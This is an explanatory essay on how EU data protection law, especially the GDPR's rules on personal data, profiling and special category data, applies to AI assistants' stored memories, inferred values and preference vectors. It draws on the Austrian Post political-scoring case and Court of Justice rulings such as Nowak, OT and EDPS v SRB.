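# Stored models of user values under data protection and profiling law

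## What is stored about a user's values, and the legal terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the recommender systems that choose items for news feeds and online shops, keep records about their users. Some of this information concerns users' values, meaning what they believe, which causes they support, and how they weigh one good against another. A stored model of values is any record that states a particular user's values or lets a system predict them. Some of these records are written in ordinary sentences, while others are lists of numbers that cannot be interpreted without the software that produced them.

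The European Union's main law on records about people is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It uses broad definitions and was not written with chatbot memory in mind, so its effect on a stored model of values depends on what the system stores, where it keeps the record and what it does with it.

Marta, an invented user, lives in Ghent and has talked to the same AI assistant for a year. The assistant's file on her contains two sentences: "Avoids meat for ethical reasons" and "Votes on environmental grounds". She mentioned the first herself while asking for recipes. She never told the assistant how she votes; its software wrote the second sentence after several conversations about local elections.

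### Written entries and summary profiles

A memory entry is one stored statement about a user. Some entries exist because the user asked for them ("remember that I don't eat meat"), but most seem to be written without a request. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under the GDPR and donated it for research. They searched the message behind each entry for wording such as "remember" or "store" and found it in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had written the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search misses indirect requests, but it would have to miss a great many for most entries to have been requested.

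Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR's definition, and 7% as touching on the subjects that the law protects most strictly, usually health. They found something psychological in 52%, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. These figures are rough because a language model labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The 28% also looks too low legally. The model was given only the text, and an entry like "prefers short answers" identifies nobody when read alone. But the GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, and each entry sits in one person's account, so on that reading nearly every entry is personal data.

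An entry is normally a line of text in the provider's database, attached to the account and separate from the language model, which stays the same. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, compare this kind of memory to a filing cabinet. When the user sends a message, the software fetches stored entries and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives, so the model answers as if the user had typed those facts again. If Marta asks for a dinner menu for six, the model receives her request along with the sentence about meat and suggests a vegetarian menu. Once she deletes the sentence, the effect should stop, unless the same fact remains in an old chat that the assistant can still search.

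A memory profile is all the stored information about a user that an assistant consults when it answers. It may be the whole set of entries or a summary that a language model has written from past conversations. A summary is usually stored in the same place as the entries and given to the model in the same way, but the software produces it by condensing many chats into a few paragraphs. As a result, a statement in the summary may not trace back to anything the user typed on any one day.

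A stored statement about a user's values may also be a guess. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory (facts that a system extracts from a user's messages) from inference (conclusions that go beyond those messages). If a woman asks a chatbot to help with a sick-leave email to her manager, a model can plausibly infer something about her health and her position at work, though she has described neither. The researchers built a tool that drew such inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users evaluated 215 of them. Participants reacted with curiosity more often than distress, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was right and they would rather have hidden it. Marta's sentence about voting is an inference in this sense, and a profile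 can list it next to the sentence about meat without marking the difference.

Each provider decides what enters a profile and how much of it the user sees. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, leaves politics, religious beliefs and health out of Claude's memory unless the user turns on a setting to include them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reports that the company announced this on 25 August 2026. Under that default, Marta's profile should not include the sentence about voting, but it is less clear whether an ethical objection to meat counts as one of the excluded topics. OpenAI calls the summary that ChatGPT displays "a high-level view", and it may omit details that the assistant can draw on.

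### Preference vectors

A preference vector is a list of numbers, fitted to a user's choices, that predicts which outputs she will prefer. It contains no statements about her. Sampson and Bogen describe the general technique as user modelling, related to the methods used in content recommendation and targeted advertising. They note that it can be hard to tell which characteristics the numbers represent.

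The raw material is a set of paired choices. The system shows the user two answers to the same question, A and B, and records which one she picks. A scoring function φ, the same for every user, gives each answer a score on each of several set dimensions. Each user u has her own vector w, with one weight per dimension. The chance that u prefers A to B is then

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w·(φ(A) − φ(B))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

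The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching score difference and adding the results. The function σ turns that total into a probability, which is 0.5 for a total of zero, near 1 for a large positive total, and near 0 for a large negative one. Statisticians call this way of modelling paired choices the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

Suppose the dimensions are tradition, liberty and environment, and Marta's vector is w = (−0.5, 1.2, 2.0). She is slightly put off by appeals to tradition, likes answers that favour liberty, and likes answers that favour the environment even more. She asks what her city should do about traffic in the old centre. Answer A recommends closing the centre to cars, while answer B would leave the choice to drivers. The two score the same on tradition. A scores half a point lower on liberty and a full point higher on environment, so the difference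 φ(A) − φ(B) is (0, −0.5, 1), and the total is

(−0.5 × 0) + (1.2 × −0.5) + (2.0 × 1) = −0.6 + 2.0 = 1.4.

Since σ(1.4) is about 0.80, the model gives an 80% chance that Marta picks A. For a user with the same weights on tradition and liberty but zero on environment, the total would be −0.6 and the probability about 0.35. A system that tries to please its users would therefore give Marta answer A and the other user answer B to the same political question, because of one stored number.

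Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) built such vectors in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They split the score that a system gives to an answer (its "reward") into a shared part, φ, and a personal part, the user's vector of weights. They trained a neural network to compute φ, using the choices of many users, most of them simulated, and then held it fixed. They then fit a new user's weights by ordinary logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. To save the user effort, they ask about the pair of answers for which the current estimate is least certain. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than forty chosen at random.

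The researchers then tried the method on 28 volunteers, each of whom chose between two answers to 30 prompts. They used the first 15 choices to fit each volunteer's vector. For the other 15, the volunteer chose between a personalised answer and the standard one from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. The language model's weights did not change. In one version, the software generates several candidate answers and returns the one that scores highest for that user, so the vector can be stored in a separate table as a few numbers per person. In one of their datasets, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain from using more than about six dimensions.

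Those dimensions concerned style. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to label them, it returned names like "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", as expected, because the simulated users had tastes of that sort. Marta's vector is therefore an extrapolation that shows what the same arithmetic would do if φ scored answers on political values. Her vector is also unusually easy to interpret. A developer can multiply the shared scores by any invertible matrix and adjust the users' weights by its inverse, which changes the individual numbers without changing any prediction. Unless the developer fixes the dimensions in advance, a "2.0" in third place has no settled meaning, and a user who received a copy of her numbers without φ would learn almost nothing from them.

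*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same formula but requires weights that are never negative and that sum to one, so a single tradition score can record that Marta cares little for tradition but not that she dislikes it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the technique beyond text by fitting a weight vector to each user's choices between generated images.

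It is unclear how much these vectors capture about real individuals. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) wrote each user's weights as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. They tested this on choices from 200 participants in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though participants had supplied a median of 225 pairs each. Personal deviations gave no reliable gain on a second dataset, PRISM, either. However, on simulated users with opposed tastes, a person's own vector beat somebody else's by 40 percentage points. The researchers also found that a bug had inflated the published accuracy of LoRe, an earlier factorisation method. Its code formatted rejected answers differently from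 chosen ones, so the software could tell them apart without any knowledge of preferences. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59.

This does not refute the 67% result, but it suggests that some of the advantage may have come from features that most people like rather than from the fit to each person. Shenfeld and colleagues compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's default answers and did not try giving each volunteer answers fitted to a different volunteer. This doubt matters less for the law, because a record can be wrong about someone and still be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data.

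### Model weights tuned to one user

Training a language model sets its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. A developer can adjust these weights for a single person, but keeping a full copy of the model for each user would cost too much. The usual method therefore leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a small correction for each user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the standard form. Where a layer of the original model would turn an input x into W₀x, the personalised layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are two thin matrices specific to the user. Engineers call this pair a LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a LoRA of rank 4 has 8,000 weights, compared with a million in the layer itself.

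Training a personal LoRA on the user's history takes more computing power than a phone can spare. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid this training in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, a paper from Google. The phone feeds examples of the user's writing to a second network, the hypernetwork, which outputs a finished LoRA. The phone stores this LoRA and attaches it to the base model whenever the user asks something. The researchers tested the method on Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, measuring how many words the generated text shared with what the person had written. In almost every set-up, the score improved for more than three quarters of users compared with using a single LoRA for everyone.

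A personal LoRA changes answers by altering the model itself, without adding anything to the prompt or ranking candidate answers. If a developer tuned a model on Marta's messages, it might lean towards meatless recipes even though no sentence in her file mentioned meat. She would have nothing to read or delete, and the developer would probably have to make a new LoRA to correct one belief. The published tests cover writing style and general interests, so a LoRA that encodes someone's politics is still conjecture, though not far-fetched. In 2025 Sampson and Bogen still described fine-tuning as mostly a tool for adapting models to groups or specialist fields, and tuning to a single account as only "conceivable".

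### The legal terms

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person is identifiable if someone can single them out, directly or indirectly, through a name, an account number, an online identifier or facts about, for example, their cultural or social identity. Marta's memory entries are stored under her account, so they are easy to link to her. Her vector may be harder to link. If the provider stores it under a random number and keeps the table matching numbers to accounts elsewhere, the vector is pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person only by using additional information kept separately. Case law determines whether the vector still relates to an identifiable person when it is held by a company without that table.

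The EU institutions are negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but these definitions remain in force for now. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data.

Article 9 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) bans the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These are data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and several other matters. The exception most relevant to an assistant is the user's explicit consent. "Votes on environmental grounds" looks like a political opinion, and "avoids meat for ethical reasons" is arguably a philosophical belief, though "avoids meat" alone might be only a taste. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the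 view in *Special category data* that an inferred detail may also count, depending on whether the organisation draws the inference intentionally or treats someone differently because of it. That guidance concerns the UK's version of the GDPR and does not bind EU authorities.

Lawyers also sort data by origin. Provided data are what a person states, such as Marta's remark about meat. Observed data are what a system records of her behaviour, such as which articles she opens and for how long. Inferred data are what a system derives from either, including the sentence about her vote and every number in her preference vector. The distinction matters because one GDPR right covers only data the person has provided.

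Under Article 4(4), profiling means that software uses someone's personal data to assess what that person is like, for instance by predicting her preferences, interests or behaviour. A preference vector fits this definition closely because it is used only to predict preferences. A memory entry that repeats what Marta typed fits less well, because storing a fact is processing but does not necessarily involve evaluation. The case for calling it profiling is much stronger if the software infers from her chats how she votes.

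Profiling counts as automated decision-making under Article 22 only if it results in a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A refused loan may well have such effects, but a vegetarian menu does not.

The duties under the GDPR fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed. For a chatbot, the controller is ordinarily the company that offers it. A cloud firm that stores the memory database on that company's behalf is a processor. These roles are less clear for a personal LoRA that never leaves the phone, since the company designed the process but may hold no copy of the result.

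Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR. The national authorities agree on common guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Disputes about what the law means can go up to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whose interpretation binds national courts.

### The user's rights

Chapter III of the GDPR, *Rights of the data subject*, sets out what a person may require of a controller. Six of its articles bear on stored values:

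- Article 15, access: she may ask whether the controller processes data about her, and obtain a copy along with the purposes, the recipients and any available information on the source.
- Article 16, correction: she may require the controller to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data.
- Article 17, deletion: she may require erasure on certain grounds, for example that she has withdrawn her consent and no other legal basis remains.
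- Article 20, portability: she may receive the data she has provided in a machine-readable format and pass them to another controller, where automated processing rests on consent or a contract.
- Article 21, objection: she may object to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task, which the controller can continue only on compelling grounds or for legal claims, and she may stop direct marketing outright.
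- Article 22, automated decisions: she may refuse to be subject to them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent.

The controller must normally respond within one month and free of charge, though it may take two months more over complex or numerous requests.

The drafters wrote these rights with readable records in mind, and Marta could use most of them on her two sentences fairly easily. It is less clear what it would mean to correct a weight of 2.0, or to hand over a LoRA in a form that another assistant could use. For such records, courts and authorities have to ask whether the record is personal data, whether its use is profiling or an automated decision, and what the user may demand.

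## Austrian Post: guessed political leanings as personal data

The sentence about Marta's vote is a guess, and her provider could argue that a guess made by software is not information about her. Between 2019 and 2026, Austrian courts dealt with a very similar argument in a dispute over political scores that the national postal company had assigned to millions of people.

### How Austrian Post made the scores

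Österreichische Post AG, or Austrian Post, delivers mail and supplies addresses to advertisers for a fee. The disputed records held each person's title, name, address and date of birth, along with a "party affinity" for each of five political parties. Each affinity was a four-level rating, from "very low" to "very high", of the person's likely interest in that party's election advertising.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, describes how Austrian Post estimated people's interest in party advertising. From 2017, polling institutes ran anonymous surveys for the company, asking people about their age, education, income and place of residence, and whether election advertising from the parties interested them. Austrian Post then formed marketing groups from these characteristics. Using the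 surveys and regional election results, it calculated how likely a person in each group was to be interested in each party's advertising. Finally, it placed named people in the groups and copied each group's ratings into their records without asking for their consent.

An advertiser may pay for such a rating even though it is wrong about most of the people who receive it. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of all adults are interested in a green party's advertising, but 30% of graduates in their thirties in one district of Vienna are. If the company rates everyone in that group "high", it will be wrong about seven in ten of them, but a mailing to the group will still reach twice as many interested readers as a random mailing of the same size.

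Marta's file is based on her own conversations and her vector on her own choices, whereas Austrian Post assigned group averages to individuals. If a group average counts as information about an individual, a number fitted to her own behaviour should qualify more easily.

### The ban, the fine and the claim for damages

Austria's data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2019, after press reports about the scores, and reached a decision about five weeks later. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019), the authority found that the company was processing political opinions without explicit consent or any other legal basis. It immediately banned the processing and ordered the company to erase the scores and redo its impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires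 before high-risk processing. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the ban on appeal in November 2020, but lifted the erasure order because Austrian Post had by then deleted the scores, apart from those it needed for litigation. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) dismissed the company's further appeal in December 2021.

A separate fine took almost seven years to become final. The authority set it at €18 million in October 2019, for the scores and for reusing data about parcels and house moves in marketing. According to the law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Austria* (2026), the Federal Administrative Court cancelled it because the authority had not named a responsible individual. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that authorities can fine companies directly, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the Austrian case back to the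 Federal Administrative Court, which imposed a €16 million fine in December 2024. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reduced this to €13 million in June 2026, ending the case. About 2.2 million people had scores, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*.

In its 2024 judgment, the Federal Administrative Court also rejected the company's view that the scores posed no high risk to anyone. *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2B Advice, 2025) reports that the judges were concerned that the scores made targeted political influence possible and that a leak could harm the people concerned. Both concerns apply to an AI assistant. A leaked file would expose Marta's politics, and the assistant, unlike a printed leaflet, can use the file to adjust what it tells her about politics during a conversation.

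One man sued Austrian Post in the civil courts because it had rated him as likely to be interested in advertising from the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ). He sought an order against further processing and €1,000 in damages. JD Supra reports that the rating offended him and that he complained of great upset, loss of confidence and exposure. According to CMS, the Supreme Court, Austria's highest civil court, held in April 2021 that the rating was special category data because it attributed a political opinion to him, and that processing it without his explicit consent was unlawful. The court referred the questions about damages to the Court of Justice.

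That court answered in May 2023, in case C-300/21, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023). The claimant must also show that the breach caused damage, but the damage does not have to reach any level of seriousness. So if Marta's provider unlawfully stored the sentence about her vote, she would receive nothing for the breach itself, but she could claim for distress if she proved that she suffered it and that the breach caused it.

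The Court of Justice did not decide whether the scores were personal data, because the Austrian judges had not asked. The rulings on that point come only from Austrian courts, so a Belgian court hearing Marta's case could in principle disagree with them.

### When information relates to a person

Personal data must relate to a person, and that person must be identifiable. Austrian Post stored its scores next to names, so the parties argued only about whether the scores related to the people named. (A vector without a name raises the other problem, which came before the Court of Justice in the Single Resolution Board case.)

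The leading judgment on "relating to" is *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the accountants' professional body for his script. The Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It decided the case under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with practically the same definition of personal data. The Court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to that person by its content, purpose or effect. The answers showed what Nowak knew and how he reasoned (content). The professional body had collected them to assess his ability (purpose), and the result could affect his chances of entering the profession (effect). The comments were personal data even though they were opinions and the examiner might have been wrong.

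Any one of these links is enough, and the Federal Administrative Court found all three in the party affinities. Each rating was a direct statement about a person, even though nobody knew that person's real opinion. Advertisers used the ratings to avoid sending leaflets to people who would ignore them, so the ratings affected whether a person received a party's advertising.

Austrian Post relied on *YS* (C-141/12), a 2014 judgment that had reached the opposite result. Applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands had asked to see the internal notes in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court of Justice held that the facts about the applicants in those notes were personal data but that the legal analysis was not, because it was at most information about how the authority had understood the law and applied it to the applicant. The Court reasoned that the right of access exists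 so that people can check data about themselves, and that extending it to legal analysis would turn it into a right to see government documents.

*YS* and *Nowak* are hard to reconcile, since an official's assessment of an application also affects the applicant, usually more than an exam mark affects a candidate. The difference seems to be that an examiner evaluates the candidate, while the Dutch official was working out what the law required. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof similarly held that a legal analysis was not comparable to a calculated result that describes a particular person's political leanings.

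*YS* probably excludes very little of what an assistant stores from the definition of personal data. If the software logged that the provider's rules allow it to help Marta with a campaign leaflet, the reasoning about those rules might not be her personal data. But her two memory entries are, because each is a statement about her, whoever wrote it.

The "environment" weight of 2.0 in her vector is harder to call a statement, because it cannot be interpreted without the scoring function φ. But the provider computed it to predict her choices, which satisfies the purpose test. It also satisfies the effect test, because it helps determine which answer about the city's traffic she receives. Under *Nowak*, the number therefore relates to her even if its content is obscure.

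### The objection that a score is only a guess

Austrian Post argued that its ratings described anonymous marketing groups and that placing someone in a group produced at most an assumption about them. The lawyer Rainer Knyrim had defended this position in a 2019 article, where he described the ratings as abstract averages that the company merely ascribed to people. A court of first instance had agreed with him. The company also argued that the opposite view would make publishing election results unlawful, since anyone who knows where a person lives can look up how the district voted.

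The courts replied that an election table has no entry for any individual. A reader may draw conclusions from it about a neighbour, but the publisher has not done so. Austrian Post had drawn such a conclusion itself by attaching a rating to a named person and processing it in that form. It did not matter that the rating came from surveys of other people. Its accuracy did not matter either, because personal data include estimates and judgments about someone as well as facts. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof considered all this so clear that it saw no need to consult the Court of Justice.

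The structure of the GDPR supports this reply, since the right to correction would make no sense if inaccurate statements were not personal data. People wrongly rated as FPÖ sympathisers would also be worse off than real sympathisers, because they could not demand to see the rating. How someone corrects an inference is a harder question, which belongs under the rights of access and correction.

The objection has some force against a record with no evidence behind it. The Federal Administrative Court noted that the party affinities were not completely random, because they rested on correlations in polls and election results. Personal vectors may sometimes fail even that standard, since individual weights hardly improved predictions for real users in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues. A vector made mostly of noise would reveal little about Marta. But the provider would have fitted it to predict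 her choices and would be using it to select her answers, so it would still be linked to her by purpose and effect.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof limited how far this reasoning extends. A man had asked a credit bureau for the statistics behind his credit score, and the court set aside a lower court's order that the bureau supply them. PPC Land reports that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted that the score was personal data but held that general economic statistics, which may be identical for many people, do not become one person's data just because a bureau used them to calculate his score. The Court of Justice had drawn a comparable distinction in *Nowak*, where the exam questions as such were not the candidate's personal data.

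Marta's vector w corresponds to the credit score, and the function φ, which is the same for every user, corresponds to the shared statistics. She could probably demand her weights as personal data, but not φ, which she would need to interpret them. The Austrian court left open whether the man could obtain an explanation under the separate rules on automated decisions.

Average weights are a borderline case. A system may start every new user with the same average weights and adjust them as the user makes choices. These averages look like the credit bureau's statistics when they are in a table of model settings, but much more like party affinities once the provider copies them into a particular user's account and uses them to select answers for her.

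### When an inference becomes special category data

Article 9 covers personal data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and Austrian Post argued that derived figures reveal nothing. Knyrim had proposed that only something that came from the person could reveal an opinion. The Austrian Supreme Court rejected this because Article 9 protects people from discrimination, among other things, and a suspected opinion can lead to discrimination just as a real one can. For example, an employer who refuses to hire supposed FPÖ voters also harms someone whose rating is wrong.

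The main EU authority on inferred data is *OT* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded body, known in the case as OT, to declare his private interests, and the ethics commission would publish much of the declaration online. The published details included the name of his spouse, cohabitee or partner, and a reader can often infer sexual orientation from the two names together. The Court held that publishing such data amounted to processing special category data, because they could reveal sexual orientation indirectly, through comparison or deduction. It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of giving these data stronger protection.

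The deduction in *OT* was short and fairly reliable. Two years later, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the Court accepted a weaker one. It held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were data concerning health, even though the link to the customer's own health was only probable because the customer might be buying for somebody else.

The Austrian courts ruled before *OT* and set a somewhat clearer threshold. The Supreme Court conceded that Article 9 does not cover data merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted this reasoning and added that an indirect indication is enough if an average, objective outsider could recognise it. The party affinities easily met that standard because the company had sold them to political parties.

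Austrian Post also pointed out that only some combinations of ratings showed a clear preference. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that disliking a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude, so the assessment does not depend on a particular person's rating. Likewise, if a vector's "environment" dimension measures political preference, a user with a weight of zero would have as much protection as Marta with her 2.0.

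### How far the special category reaches

On a broad reading of *OT*, data are special category data whenever someone could deduce a protected fact from them. The Court of Justice strengthened this reading in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was seeking it. The argument for this reading is that exposure harms a user whatever the company intended, and that a test based on intention would reward providers for not examining what their systems learn.

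Language models have made it easy to deduce sensitive facts from ordinary records. *OT* concerned a conclusion that any reader could draw from two names, but a model can make a plausible guess at someone's politics from a year of questions about cooking, rent and holidays. If Article 9 covers every record that allows such a guess, it covers nearly every chat history and nearly every model of values. Providers would then need explicit consent, or another Article 9 exception, for almost everything they store, and the law would no longer separate sensitive data from other data.

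The narrower reading covers only records that someone makes or uses to reveal a belief. The ICO's UK guidance, with its questions about intention and treatment, comes close to this reading. The EDPB took a middle position in its guidelines on targeting social media users, finalized in 2021. Under these guidelines, a platform that sorts users by supposed political or religious belief processes special category data even if the sorting is wrong. A record that someone visited a place of worship once or a few times generally does not qualify by itself, but its context or how a company uses it can change that.

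After *Meta*, a test that depends only on the provider's intention is hard to defend. The Austrian threshold, which depends on what the record shows an ordinary observer, is easier to reconcile with the case law. It would cover a record that plainly conveys a political leaning, but not one from which only a determined analyst could infer it. The Court of Justice has not adopted this threshold, however, and *Lindenapotheke* suggests that the Court is willing to interpret sensitive data quite broadly.

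Even under the broad reading, not every model of values would be special category data, because many values are not protected beliefs. A record that someone prefers short answers, or cares more about price than quality, reveals no political or philosophical beliefs unless that preference correlates with them.

"Votes on environmental grounds" is special category data on any of these readings. It describes a political opinion in plain words, and the software wrote it to record one. After the ruling on indifference, it should not matter that the sentence names no party. If the provider deleted the sentence but kept the conversations about local elections, the result would be less certain, because the Austrian Supreme Court did not decide whether innocuous data, such as an address, come under Article 9 when a company uses them to work out someone's politics.

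The sentence about meat depends on what counts as a philosophical belief, which the GDPR does not define. British employment tribunals have reached different results on the same term in equality law. In *Conisbee v Crossley Farms* (2019), a tribunal refused to treat vegetarianism as a philosophical belief, partly because people give up meat for so many reasons. In *Casamitjana v League Against Cruel Sports* (2020), another accepted ethical veganism, which affected most of the claimant's daily choices. Neither decision is binding in other cases, but they suggest that the words "for ethical reasons" in Marta's file could be decisive. A provider that shortened the entry to "avoids meat" would lower its legal risk and could still suggest recipes almost as well. If the longer version is special category data, the provider needs an exception to store it, and mentioning the fact while asking for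 recipes would hardly amount to explicit consent.

The "environment" number is the least certain of the three. If the developer defined that dimension in advance as agreement with environmental politics, then 2.0 is very close to a "high" party affinity, and the Austrian reasoning applies almost unchanged. An ordinary observer couldn't see a political opinion in the number if the software learned its dimensions without labels, but the provider could still find one by using the vector to rank pairs of political answers. On the broad reading, that possibility might be enough to bring the number under Article 9. On the narrower reading, it would depend on how the vector is used. If it is used to choose which view of the city's traffic Marta reads, it is being used as a record of her politics. A vector that only adjusts tone and length, like the one Shenfeld and colleagues tested, would probably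 stay outside Article 9.

A provider that wrongly concludes its guesses about users are not personal data may not be able to plead honest error. Austrian Post's data protection manager and data protection officer had reviewed the party affinities before the dispute. The company concluded that the ratings did not relate to individuals, so it never considered Article 9. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026) is an official summary of one point in the final ruling on the fine. The judges accepted the review as a reason to lower the fine but still found the company grossly negligent.

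## The Single Resolution Board case: preference vectors without a name

Austrian Post kept its party ratings next to people's names. An assistant's provider can instead pseudonymise Marta's preference vector and send it to companies that never learn which account it belongs to. The Court of Justice has ruled on several records of roughly this kind, and its rulings depend on who holds the record and what other information the holder can obtain.

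### Visitor logs and consent strings

Patrick Breyer sued the German state to stop federal websites from storing his IP address after each visit. The address was dynamic, meaning that his internet provider assigned a new one at every connection. The websites could not identify him from their own logs, and only the provider could. German lawyers disagreed about whether this made the address personal data. On an "objective" view, data are personal if anyone at all can identify the person, while on a "relative" view it depends on whether the body holding the data can do so.

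In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice held that data can be personal even if its holder lacks some of the information needed to identify the person. The holder must have means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use, which can include help from others. A means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. German law apparently barred the internet provider from giving Breyer's name directly to the state's websites. After a cyberattack, however, the state could ask the competent authority to get the name from the provider. Subject to a check by the German court, that route made the IP address personal data when the state held it, even though nobody had shown that the state wanted to identify Breyer.

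The record in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024) looks more like a preference vector. When someone clicks through a cookie banner, software encodes her choices about the use of her data in a string of characters called the TC String, which websites, data brokers and advertising platforms can read. IAB Europe, an association of the online advertising industry, wrote the rules for the string but had no direct access to its members' data. The Court held that the string is personal data if someone can link it by reasonable means to an identifier such as the IP address of the user's device, even though IAB Europe could not make that link without outside help. The Court later explained that IAB Europe, like the German state, had legal means of getting the missing information from others.

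A record of choices is personal data if it can be linked to somebody, even if it isn't unique. Two people who click the same boxes get much the same TC String. Marta's vector is a more detailed record than a cookie choice, and her provider stores it specifically to look it up when she logs in.

### The comments sent to Deloitte

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it took over the rescue of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It wrote down or converted the bank's capital instruments and transferred the shares to Banco Santander. It then had to decide whether to compensate the affected shareholders and creditors, and it invited them to comment. After proving their identity and their holdings, they received a personal link to an online form with seven questions. The form attached a random 33-digit code to each comment. The SRB staff who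 read the comments could see neither the names nor the key that linked names to codes.

The SRB received 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates, from 2,855 people. It sent 1,104 to Deloitte, the consulting firm whose valuation of the bank they discussed. Deloitte also received the comments' codes but never had access to the identity documents. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU bodies, because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2023. In September 2025, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The case arose under the regulation that binds EU institutions, but the Court reads that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

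The General Court had faulted the EDPS for not examining the content, purpose and effect of the comments, the three links from *Nowak*. The Court of Justice considered this unnecessary for opinions, because an opinion is "an expression of a person's thinking" and therefore relates to its author. This helps anyone claiming rights over stored values. Marta's remark about meat relates to her because she expressed it, and the same is arguably true of each choice between answers A and B, since choosing an answer expresses a view of it. Her vector is the software's estimate rather than her own expression, so it still has to satisfy *Nowak*, which it does through its purpose and effect.

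The harder point was whether the commenters were identifiable. The EDPS, supported by the EDPB, argued that coded data remain personal data for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The Court disagreed. The SRB had the key, so the comments were still personal data for the SRB. They might not be for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the coding while it had the comments and that the coding really prevented it from working out who wrote them, including by cross-checking against other data. The Court reasoned that the "reasonably likely means" test would be pointless if coded data were always personal for everyone. It added that a body that cannot identify people cannot perform duties that depend on knowing who they are, such as informing them.

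The title of Chiara's (2025) case note, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, sums up the result. The Court said that Deloitte's copy could be anonymous but did not find that it was. The European Commission has proposed writing a similar relative approach into the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus.

The EDPB had warned that controllers would be able to avoid the law by transferring data to someone else. The Court answered that the data can become personal again. If Deloitte passed the comments to someone who could reasonably identify their authors, the comments would be personal data both for that transfer and for any processing by the new holder. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that believes its copy is anonymous has no duty under the GDPR to record where it sends the data. The person concerned may therefore never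 learn of the transfer that made the data personal again.

The SRB still lost on its privacy statement. The Court held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the controller collects the data, and that identifiability must be judged at that moment and from the controller's perspective. This information helps people decide whether to hand over their data, so the SRB should have named Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court sent the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration, back to the General Court.

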